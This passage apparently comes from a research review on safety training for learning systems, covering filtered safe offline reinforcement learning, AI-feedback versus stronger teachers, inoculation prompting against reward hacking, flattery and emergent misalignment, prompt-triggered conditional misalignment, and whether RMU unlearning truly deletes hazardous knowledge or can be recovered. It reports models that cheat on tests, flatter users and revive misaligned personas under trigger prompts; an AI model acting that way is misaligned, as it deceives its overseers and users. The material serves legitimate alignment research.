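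The first figure in each cell is the average cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is unsafe. The second is the reward, scaled so that 0 is the lowest total observed for the task and 1 is the highest.

| Method | 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks | 8 Bullet Safety Gym tasks | 9 driving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 3.03 / 0.46 | 3.36 / 0.64 | 2.06 / 0.42 |
| BC-Safe | 0.75 / 0.34 | 0.82 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.18 |
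| CDT | 1.06 / 0.54 | 1.04 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.42 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 / 0.50 | 3.11 / 0.74 | 2.05 / 0.54 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 / 0.39 | 3.80 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.02 |
| CPQ | 2.79 / 0.27 | 1.12 / 0.33 | 0.06 / −0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 / 0.37 | 2.55 / 0.55 | 2.77 / 0.58 |

The filter alone cut the average cost by about three quarters. BC-Safe was the only method whose average cost stayed within the limit in all three groups. It met the limit on 23 of the 29 robot tasks, while CDT met it on 14. Several specialized methods were about as unsafe as imitating all the data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated costs, because a method that underestimates an action's cost barely penalizes it.

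BC-Safe also earned less reward than BC-All in every group. CDT earned much more than BC-Safe, and its average cost on the robot tasks was only about 5% over the limit, so its design adds something that the filter lacks. CDT can also adjust to a new cost limit without retraining, while BC-Safe has to be retrained on a new selection of runs.

Liu and colleagues made the recordings by training policies in a simulator with CPO, FOCOPS and other safe methods, using many different cost limits. BC-Safe picks out and copies safe behaviour that those methods produced, so it can't replace them in a setting where nobody has recorded safe behaviour yet.

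*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) gives further evidence that the filter matters. CDT's stated safety mechanism is its target cost, but it broke the limit on eight navigation tasks even with the target set to a fifth of the limit. It became safe when Haroon and Fleming retrained it on a filtered selection of runs.

They also found that the filter has to keep whole runs. On 15 tasks, imitating complete safe runs met the limit on 12, while imitating safe segments met it on only two. Their explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, which a filter on shorter pieces breaks up. The loss of reward varied widely between tasks. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, filtering whole runs cut the cost from 175 to 6 and left the reward almost unchanged. On PointGoal1, it cut the cost from 37 to 13 and the reward by 40%.

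At least one specialized method now does better than the ones in the table. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, FOCAL, met the limit on every task evaluated, with rewards that matched or exceeded those of competing methods. FOCAL's stated mechanism is to pursue reward in situations where it estimates that safety is achievable and to reduce danger in the others. But it also contains two filters. Training skips recorded actions that seem unsafe in an otherwise safe situation, and the finished policy screens several candidate actions before choosing one. The benchmark scores alone can't show how much each part contributes.

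### When safe runs are scarce

BC-Safe requires the total cost of every run. Haroon and Fleming's own method requires much less information. It learns to rank runs from comparisons of short clips, then checks a proposed selection using yes-or-no safety labels on 200 runs. It certifies the selection if, with 90% confidence, at most a quarter of the selected runs are unsafe.

The method certified a selection on only four of the 15 tasks. The smallest possible selection is the top 15% of runs, so the method can't meet this standard if fewer than about 11% of all runs are safe. On the other tasks, Haroon and Fleming trained on a cautious, uncertified selection instead. The policies met the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks. The certificate applies to the training data and doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

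*DexDICE* (2026) works with even less labelled data, using ten safe runs and ten high-performing runs per task alongside a large unlabelled collection. It met the cost limit on 31 of 38 tasks, while plain behaviour cloning and several variants often exceeded it. Ten runs cover few of the situations a robot will encounter, so the unlabelled runs have to cover the rest.

Sometimes the only labelled runs are unsafe, and filtering them out would discard all the available information about safety. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from 50 runs labelled as undesirable and 200 unlabelled ones. BC-Safe couldn't be used here because nobody has identified the safe runs. SafeMIL's policies were safer than those learned by imitating the unlabelled runs, with no loss of reward. *OSIL* (2026) similarly uses unsafe runs to learn a cost for each step, and it outperformed the methods it was compared with on six tasks.

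### The author of the demonstrations

When language models write the training data, the strength of the model that wrote it can matter as much as how the data is selected. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges in RLHF with a language model. The model being trained first imitates demonstrations from a *teacher* model. It then writes its own answers and is trained further on a *critic* model's preferences between them. The stated mechanism is that these preferences improve the model beyond what it learned by imitation.

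Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that popular training sets used GPT-3.5 as the teacher, while the critic was usually the stronger GPT-4. The feedback might only be making up for weak demonstrations. To test this, they trained several open models on the same prompts and varied both the teacher and the use of feedback. In the runs with feedback, the models imitated demonstrations for 10% of the prompts and learned from the critic through DPO for the rest. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with those of an older model.

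When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, feedback from GPT-4 often raised a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But every model did at least as well by imitating GPT-4 on all the prompts, with no feedback. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback added little or nothing. The gains from feedback and from a stronger teacher therefore overlapped almost completely. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

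GPT-4 also judged these tests, which should have favoured training on its preferences. However, it may prefer answers that imitate its own style, which would help the models trained on its demonstrations. An independent judge would give a fairer comparison.

Sharma and colleagues use 100 imaginary answers ranked by quality to illustrate why imitating a teacher's answers may work better than giving the student feedback on its own. The teacher's answers are typically around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can't reinforce a good answer that the student never writes. It should help more once the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher.

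One of the paper's experiments suggests that the limits of the original model matter as well as the quality of the answers. Llama 7B's win rate was 47.6% when it was trained on preferences between answers from the stronger Mistral 7B, compared with 45.0% when it was trained on preferences between its own. If poor answers were the main obstacle, the better ones should have helped more.

This study measures how well models follow instructions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about safety training. Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying the result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one, so human preferences may contain information that human demonstrations lack.

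Later work has tested weaker critics. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), Llama 2 critics with 13 and 70 billion parameters answered each prompt, then used that answer as a reference when judging others. Training on the critics' preferences improved models significantly. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a weak model on a labelled set of preferences and uses that model to label a larger set. Useful feedback evidently doesn't require the strongest available critic, but Sharma and colleagues' finding concerns the gap between the critic and the teacher. To test this for safety, researchers could train one model on a critic's own answers to harmful requests and another on its preferences, then compare how often each complies with such requests.

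## Training prompts that request the unwanted behaviour

Filtering works badly when the examples that teach a skill also contain the unwanted behaviour. If nearly every program in a training set cheats, a filter leaves almost nothing to learn from. *Inoculation prompting* keeps these examples and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Two groups developed the method at the same time and published it in October 2025 in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) focused on traits that spread from one topic to others, while Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on faults such as cheating and flattery.

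### One training example

One of Wichers and colleagues' programming problems asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number. Its only test checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The stored solution returns 2 for every input, so it passes the test but gives the wrong answer for 15. A model fine-tuned on many such solutions learns to write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

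For inoculation, the researchers add a sentence to the problem telling the model to write code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, but they leave the stored solution unchanged. After training, they remove the sentence, and the model cheats less than one trained without it. With two of the four requests they tried, the model even solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned Python syntax and the answer format from those examples.

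Tan and colleagues' main target was *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. It may praise Nazis, lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers usually measure this by asking the model open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having a language model judge the answers.

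### Three explanations

The request might work by making the behaviour permissible. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic suggest that models learn from their pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character (reported in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). If the prompt allows cheating, a well-behaved assistant could cheat too, so training on such cheating need not make the model malicious in other situations.

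Tan and colleagues' own explanation is that the request makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away". Their condition for it is equivalent to

$$\frac{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question and request})}{p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})} \;\approx\; s^{\lambda}$$

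Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the answer before training, $s$ is a score for how clearly the answer shows the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the request. If the request already makes answers with the trait more likely, training has to teach only what the request does not account for.

Suppose a model gives bad advice 1% of the time normally and 60% of the time when asked to, and training pushes that rate towards 95%. To reach 95%, training has to raise the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by 7.5 without the request but only by 2.5 with it. The request provides the other two-thirds of the increase, and that part disappears when the developer removes the request.

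Riché and Warncke (2026) add a third possibility in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Every training example contains the same sentence, so the model can learn to give bad advice only after that sentence. They call this *conditionalization*. Any fixed sentence could have this effect, and the model could also learn to show wanted traits only after the sentence.

The table shows what each process would predict if it acted alone.

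| Training prompt | Permission | Explaining away | Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that excuses the behaviour | Protects | Protects if the model follows it | Protects |
| A demand for malice, without an excuse | Fails | Protects if the model follows it | Protects |
| An unrelated sentence | Fails | Fails | Protects, but weakens wanted traits too |
| A request in thousands of wordings | Protects | Protects | Protects less |

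The last two can also work together. A request elicits the unwanted trait from the start of training, so the model may learn to associate that trait with the prompt faster than the other traits. Riché and Warncke think this is probably how inoculation works when it succeeds.

### The first experiments

Tan and colleagues began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training and still often used capitals. When the prompt requested capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The Spanish prompt also somewhat reduced the use of capitals, but not in a smaller Qwen model.

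Researchers then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, reward hacking, and odd artistic tastes, all of which can cause emergent misalignment. The prompt greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the behaviour they were trained on. The prompt doesn't present that behaviour as acceptable, so permission can't be the only reason such prompts work.

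For insecure code, Tan and colleagues also tested a placebo prompt. The real prompt stated that the model writes code for users and that its code often contains a subtle error. The placebo had nearly the same wording, but in place of the statement about errors it stated that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string of characters prevented emergent misalignment, which suggests that adding just any fixed prompt is not enough.

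In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when told "You are Alice". The Bob prompt then inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request did, but it was ineffective without the earlier training. The Alice prompt worked less well than a direct request for capitals, so a learned association can be enough but isn't reliable.

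Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", protected much less than requests for the unwanted behaviour. They also measured how strongly each prompt brought out that behaviour before training. In four of five cases, prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The correlations include neutral and unrelated prompts, so they partly reflect the difference between requests and other prompts rather than differences among requests.

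The fifth case is harder to reconcile with explaining away. None of the requests made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still protected it. This version of the model had not been trained to follow instructions, but it may have learned to follow the request early in fine-tuning, which would be closer to conditionalization. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that common inoculation prompts often fail to produce harmful advice or emergent misalignment before training, perhaps because the model refuses.

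Small changes in wording can also matter more than any of the explanations predicts. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it were.

### Prompts that request nothing

Riché and Warncke repeated seven experiments from the two papers and added unrelated training prompts, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise and a description of the model as a perfume designer. They also replaced the fixed request with rephrasings, in some cases thousands of them. The table shows how they rated the evidence for three effects of conditionalization.

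| Experiment | Unrelated prompts suppress traits | Fixed requests suppress wanted traits too | Rephrasing restores traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
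| Cheating on Python problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic replies on Reddit | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In a few cases, an unrelated prompt worked as well as one requesting the unwanted behaviour. In training on insecure code, one unrelated prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while rephrasing the real request removed its protection altogether. But unrelated prompts had unpredictable effects, and when the traits were answering in Spanish and in capitals, they strengthened both on new questions.

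In the insecure-code experiment, Riché and Warncke also trained one model without any added instruction, using Qwen's standard system prompt (the text placed before each conversation), and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant". It showed much less emergent misalignment than a model trained and tested with the same prompt. Inoculation always changes the prompt between training and testing, so a researcher making an ordinary comparison would attribute this kind of reduction to inoculation.

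Rephrasing the request worked best when the model was learning to write in French and in capitals together. A fixed request to write in capitals suppressed both traits, while varied requests restored the French but not the capitals. In most other experiments, rephrasing also restored the unwanted trait. This suggests that conditionalization had suppressed both traits, but varied wording might also make a genuine request harder to learn from, and the test can't separate the two effects.

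Riché and Warncke point out another way to misread a success. If a prompt requests exactly what the training data teaches, and the model already does this perfectly when asked, training has nothing left to change. The model then learns neither the unwanted trait nor the wanted one, which is an extreme case of explaining away rather than selective learning.

The study's evidence is limited because each plotted result comes from one random seed, the models were weaker than those in some of the original experiments, and the wanted and unwanted traits were often related. Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the protection comes from conditionalization, and they say the share depends heavily on the experiment. They still believe that when inoculation works well, it mainly targets the unwanted trait.

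Their results don't necessarily conflict with Tan and colleagues' failed placebo, which was tested on one dataset and a larger model. Riché and Warncke found that only some unrelated prompts had an effect, so one failed placebo doesn't show that every unrelated prompt will fail.

### When the behaviour comes back

If training ties a trait to a prompt, restoring the prompt should bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues call misalignment that appears only with certain cues *conditional misalignment*. To test for it, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all required an unusual answer format, which the researchers also used in testing.

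One of the two inoculation prompts told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and the other told it to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions.

| Prompt used in training | Tested without a system prompt | Tested with system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 3% to 19%, depending on the prompt |
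| Unexpected character | 6% | 13% with the training prompt |
| 20th-century person | 2% | Up to 13% |

In this test, the second prompt protected the model well in some contexts but made little difference under some system prompts. The rate of 13% is still no worse than that of the models trained without inoculation, which reached 19% under one prompt.

The persona itself gives much clearer evidence of conditionalization. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the models inoculated with the "unexpected character" prompt did so at most 1% of the time without the prompt but nearly always with it. In models trained without the prompt, adding it reduced the rate to zero, so its ordinary meaning can't explain why it triggered the persona in the inoculated models. Training must have given it that effect. One of the ten inoculated models kept the persona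 even without a system prompt, and the researchers left it out of these results.

The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona, even though it means the opposite of the training prompt. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt gave misaligned answers even when told to be maximally truth-seeking. The truth-seeking instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on a model trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that a sentence about writing code could revive misalignment, although their paper gives the sentence as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.

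Dubiński and colleagues also tested training data in which users ask, in many different wordings, for insecure code for teaching purposes, which gives the model a legitimate reason to write it. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar classroom explanation. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect. Giving a legitimate reason in training therefore doesn't always prevent a model from learning to be misaligned in contexts where that reason appears.

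Conditional misalignment was weaker when a model trained on its own answers. One dataset contained deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, and its inoculation prompt asked for wrong trivia answers but truthful help with everything else. Before training, this prompt produced almost no misaligned answers to the open questions. After training, the rate of misaligned answers with this prompt was 21.6% in GPT-4.1 models trained on another model's answers and 11.6% in those trained on GPT-4.1's own.

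Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to reduce misalignment, but the reasoning text accounts for only about a fifth of the drop. With the training prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment was 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning and 3.1% in the experiment with it. Training on the same new data with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%. The rest of the drop came from other differences between the experiments, perhaps including the empty reasoning markers that remained in the answers.

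These two results may help explain why inoculation has worked well in commercial training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. They measured this without the training prompt, so the figure doesn't show how much misalignment would return if the prompt were present. The result also concerns the broad misalignment that develops from reward hacking, not reward hacking itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a study by Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

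### What makes a prompt a trigger

A trigger's meaning predicts its effect poorly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training prompts to mark unsafe behaviour. Prompts that placed the model in a "quarantine" raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions. Negated versions of the training prompts, and versions that replaced the invented word with English synonyms, often revived the behaviour too, although this effect varied widely between runs.

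Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for the similarity in the network's hidden states. They inoculated Qwen models with the "malicious, evil" prompt while training them on five kinds of bad advice. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with a malicious one.

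For each test prompt $t$, they recorded the network's internal state just before it began to answer and compared it with the average state during inoculated training:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q} \cos\big(h(q, t),\, \mu\big)$$

Here $h(q,t)$ is the state for question $q$ under prompt $t$, $\mu$ is the average training state and $N$ is the number of questions. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table compares how well this measure and a standard measure of text similarity ranked the prompts by how strongly they revived the behaviour. A rank correlation of 1 means the ranking was perfect.

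| Behaviour and model size | Internal similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A harmless-looking prompt can therefore act as a trigger if it puts the network in a state similar to the one it had in training. This fits conditionalization, with the trait tied to an internal state rather than to particular words. But the evidence is correlational. A prompt might make misbehaviour more likely and also produce a similar internal state, without the state causing the misbehaviour. Kwon and colleagues would need to change the state directly to test whether it causes the behaviour.

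### Protection with the prompt present

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that restoring the inoculation prompt after training removed only some of the protection. If inoculation only hid the behaviour behind the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all of it. The study used three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two trained on text chosen to encourage good behaviour and one on unfiltered text. Fine-tuning on harmful data made 6.6 to 7.3% of the models' answers misaligned, compared with 0.2 to 0.3% with a strong inoculation prompt. Prompts that requested the unwanted trait also worked better than placebo prompts.

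The paper concludes that conditionalization can't be the whole explanation. The comparison with placebos supports this directly, because both kinds of prompt were present in training and absent in testing. The remaining protection supports it too, although a weak tie between the trait and its prompt could also explain that protection. The paper's claim that inoculation works equally well on all three models is less secure, because it allows a difference of 3 percentage points, which is large when the starting rate is about 7%.

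Wichers and colleagues got mixed results when they also requested the unwanted behaviour at test time. Their inoculated Reddit model wrote less abusive replies than the ordinary fine-tuned model, even when asked to be mean. But Qwen 2.5 cheated more on request after inoculation than after ordinary fine-tuning, and it also followed harmful instructions more often in general.

Bhalla and colleagues tested explaining away without a prompt. They altered 5% of a training set to teach a Llama model various habits, such as bringing goblins into its answers. An inoculation prompt reduced such habits, and so did subtracting a score for the habit from the training reward. Changing the reward adds no text to the prompt that could later trigger the habit. The experiment shows that removing the incentive to learn a habit can suppress it, but not that inoculation prompts work this way.

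### Less agreement without more correction

Suppressing a bad answer doesn't necessarily produce a good one. If a user claims that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 is 6, a flattering model agrees, while a good one answers 12. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 inoculation prompts on problems of this kind, in two positions and with four random seeds.

Placing the prompt after the user's message reduced agreement with false claims by 20.9 percentage points on average and by 55.3 points in the best case. But the models genuinely corrected the claim in less than 0.6% of responses under every condition. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's result.

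Wichers and colleagues reported success on a similar task. They measured how often the model confirmed false claims and, separately, how often it solved problems when the user suggested no answer. Neither measure shows whether the model corrects a mistaken user. The user was always right in their training data, so the model saw no corrections to learn from. Explaining away could keep the model from learning flattery from such data, but it couldn't teach the model to correct users.

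### Ordinary prompts for clean examples

The standard method never trains the model on the wanted behaviour without the request. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) changed this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with *stratified inoculation prompting*. They took the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait, repeated them until they made up 25% of training, and gave them varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples kept the request.

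They tested this on six pairs of traits, such as technical vocabulary with harmful financial advice, using three seeds each. On average, the stratified version kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation. In all six tests, it also reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't request it. Some of the gain came from repeating the clean examples. But when they repeated the same examples equally often and kept the request on all of them, the results were worse on both measures. Only the prompt on the clean examples differed, so the contrast between prompts must have helped.

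Another test shows that models learn how often a trait follows the request. In training examples that included the request, Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the faulty answers with clean ones. When they then tested the models with the request, the unwanted trait appeared less often, roughly in proportion to the share replaced. If the models were simply obeying the request, we would not expect the trait's frequency to follow the training data so closely.

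The stratified version doesn't remove the unwanted trait, which still appears on request. It also depends on choosing the clean examples carefully, because treating faulty examples as clean made the trait much more common under ordinary prompts, while the opposite mistake had little effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the original request as a learned trigger and tries to disable it by training the inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the prompt includes the request.

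### How well each explanation holds up

The idea that these prompts work by giving permission has the weakest support as a general explanation. A prompt that demands malice can protect the model even though it excuses nothing, and the model can remain misaligned under some conditions even when the prompt gives a legitimate excuse. Permission may still matter for behaviour that is bad only because nobody allowed it, such as cheating on a test. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation works less well for behaviour that models associate more strongly with malice, but their few examples differ in too many other ways to test this.

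The explaining-away hypothesis best accounts for why real requests work better than placebos, and the experiment with Bob is hard to explain without it. But it can't account for everything, because some requests protect a model that doesn't follow them before training, and some unrelated prompts also protect the model.

Conditionalization clearly occurs, since a sentence that suppressed the Hitler persona in other models brought it back in models trained with that sentence. Conditionalization probably also contributes to the measured protection in many experiments, especially those with small models and a single fixed prompt. The most plausible account is that the request reduces what the model has to learn, and training ties much of the rest to the prompt. Nobody has reliably measured how much each process contributes, and the proportions probably differ between models, traits and wordings.

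## Unlearning that suppresses knowledge without deleting it

Whereas inoculation changes what a model learns during training, *machine unlearning* tries to remove something unwanted that a model has already learned, without training a new model. A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, so a jailbreak may extract it unless the knowledge is removed. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has become one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU's stated mechanism is that it removes the chosen knowledge from the model.

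### How RMU works

RMU needs two collections of text. The *forget set* covers the knowledge to remove, such as research papers on dangerous biology. The *retain set* represents everything else, and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Before training, the program draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. RMU then adjusts three neighbouring layers of the model to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

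Here $h(t)$ is the model's hidden state for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the same state in the original model. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training keeps the hidden states for other text close to the original model's.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, with $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the hidden state for a word in a hazardous passage starts at (1, 0), the first term of the loss is 25 + 64 = 89. Moving the state to (5, 7) cuts this term to 2. If the same update moves the state for a word in a harmless passage from (2, 1) to (2, 2), the second term adds $\alpha$ to the loss. Training therefore favours changes that disturb hidden states only on hazardous text. Later layers can't use the disturbed states properly, and the model often produces gibberish.

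Li and colleagues tested RMU on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The accuracy of the language model Zephyr-7B fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on hazardous biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### What a low score can mean

Nothing in the formula rewards deletion. A model would score about 25% whether it had lost the facts or still had them but couldn't use them because its hidden states were scrambled. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) similarly finds that small changes near a model's output can distort its test scores while its internal features stay intact.

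Li and colleagues anticipated this problem and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states, to pick the right answer from the four options. The probe did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which they took as evidence that RMU doesn't merely hide the information. But they concede in the same paper that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers.

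Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a more demanding probe. They trained a new output layer to write whole answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the rest. RMU had a lower multiple-choice score in biology than two competing methods (31.2% against about 42%), but the probe recovered substantially more from RMU's hidden states than from theirs. A trained probe can guess some answers from the style of the questions, so a model that had never learned the facts would be a useful control.

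The paper also proves that a model can hide information completely from its output. Suppose a fact shifts the hidden state along some direction $v$, and moving along $v$ changes the output scores by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from a shift common to all tokens. Under the paper's assumptions,

$$\text{information in the output} \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu), \qquad \text{information in the hidden state} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

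where $\mu$ is the shift, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$, and $N(\mu)$ equals the variance of $\mu$ if it is normally distributed. With a variance of 4, noise of 1 and $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the output carries at most 0.0004 units of information and the hidden state at least 0.8. The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, not that RMU does it. It also concerns the final output layer, whereas RMU disturbs earlier ones.

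### Cancelling the disturbance

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, tested more directly what happens when the disturbance is removed. It compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU version. On hazardous prompts, the hidden states of the two models diverged sharply at the layer RMU targets, and the RMU model's states became much larger. When the researchers estimated the added signal and cancelled it, the model became coherent again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. That is roughly 54% and 35% accuracy, based on the scores in the original RMU paper.

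Suppression therefore explains most of RMU's effect in biology and nearly half in cybersecurity. The rest may be closer to deletion. According to the note, RMU may turn neurons that once handled hazardous topics into sources of noise, which would erase their original contribution, but preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. The investigation took a few days and covered one model.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

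*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to determine whether each of 12 unlearning methods suppresses knowledge or deletes it. The study used image classifiers rather than language models, and it did not test RMU. Each classifier had to forget one class of image, either birds in CIFAR-10 or gas pumps in ImageNette, a ten-class dataset.

Jang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each number tends to respond to one recognizable feature, so the team can change that feature separately. They picked out the features most specific to the forgotten class. Removing these from the original classifier cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and barely affected the other classes.

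They then showed the same pictures to the original and unlearned classifiers and changed each chosen feature in the unlearned one:

$$\text{restored} = \text{unlearned} + 10 \times (\text{original} - \text{unlearned})$$

If the unlearned classifier recognizes the class again, they call the result suppression. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for five of the methods after features were restored at layer 10, the deepest layer tested.

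| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Bad-T | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods recovered to above 80% on both datasets in at least one layer. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress knowledge rather than delete it.

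The retraining result is odd, however. That classifier was pretrained on general pictures and then trained only on the classes to keep. Jang and colleagues say that it inherited its bird features from pretraining, which is plausible, but it presumably never learned to attach the label "bird" to them. The multiplier may explain the result. A feature with a value of 2 in the original and 0 in the unlearned classifier becomes 20, and a signal that strong could push the classifier towards a label for reasons other than retained knowledge. Amplifying unrelated features by the same amount, as a control, would test this.

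The restored values also come from the original classifier, so recovery shows that the later layers still respond to the features, but not that the unlearned classifier still produces them. EU-K's perfect score may overstate deletion, because if the layers it resets come after the point of restoration, the earlier layers could still contain everything about birds. The study is good evidence that 0% accuracy doesn't establish deletion, but weaker evidence about which methods delete knowledge.

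### A small part of the forget set is enough

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that RMU needs very little text to work. If it deleted facts one by one, it should need text that covers most of them. With a random 5% of the biology forget set, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous questions to 28.0%, compared with 30.5% for the full set. General knowledge was nearly the same (56.7% and 57.5%), and more careful ways of choosing the 5% did no better than random selection.

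This *coreset effect* appears only with more passes through the smaller set. With 1% of the text, RMU needed over 70 passes instead of the usual one. At the same batch size, 70 passes through 1% of the text give about 70% as many updates as one pass through all of it, so the amount of training seems to matter much more than the variety of text.

Pal and colleagues attribute the effect to a small number of keywords. They had a language model extract the words most related to biosecurity from the small sets, and training on those words alone produced most of the reduction in accuracy.

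A method that learns to recognize a topic and disturb the hidden states whenever it comes up would behave this way. But the effect doesn't prove suppression. Li and colleagues designed RMU to generalize from limited samples, and Pal and colleagues suspect that the forget set is highly repetitive. Unlearning from small sets may also be less durable. In tests with another method, NPO, which makes the forget-set text less probable, some models unlearned from small sets regained the knowledge faster when later fine-tuned on unrelated data.

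### Forget-set words in harmless questions

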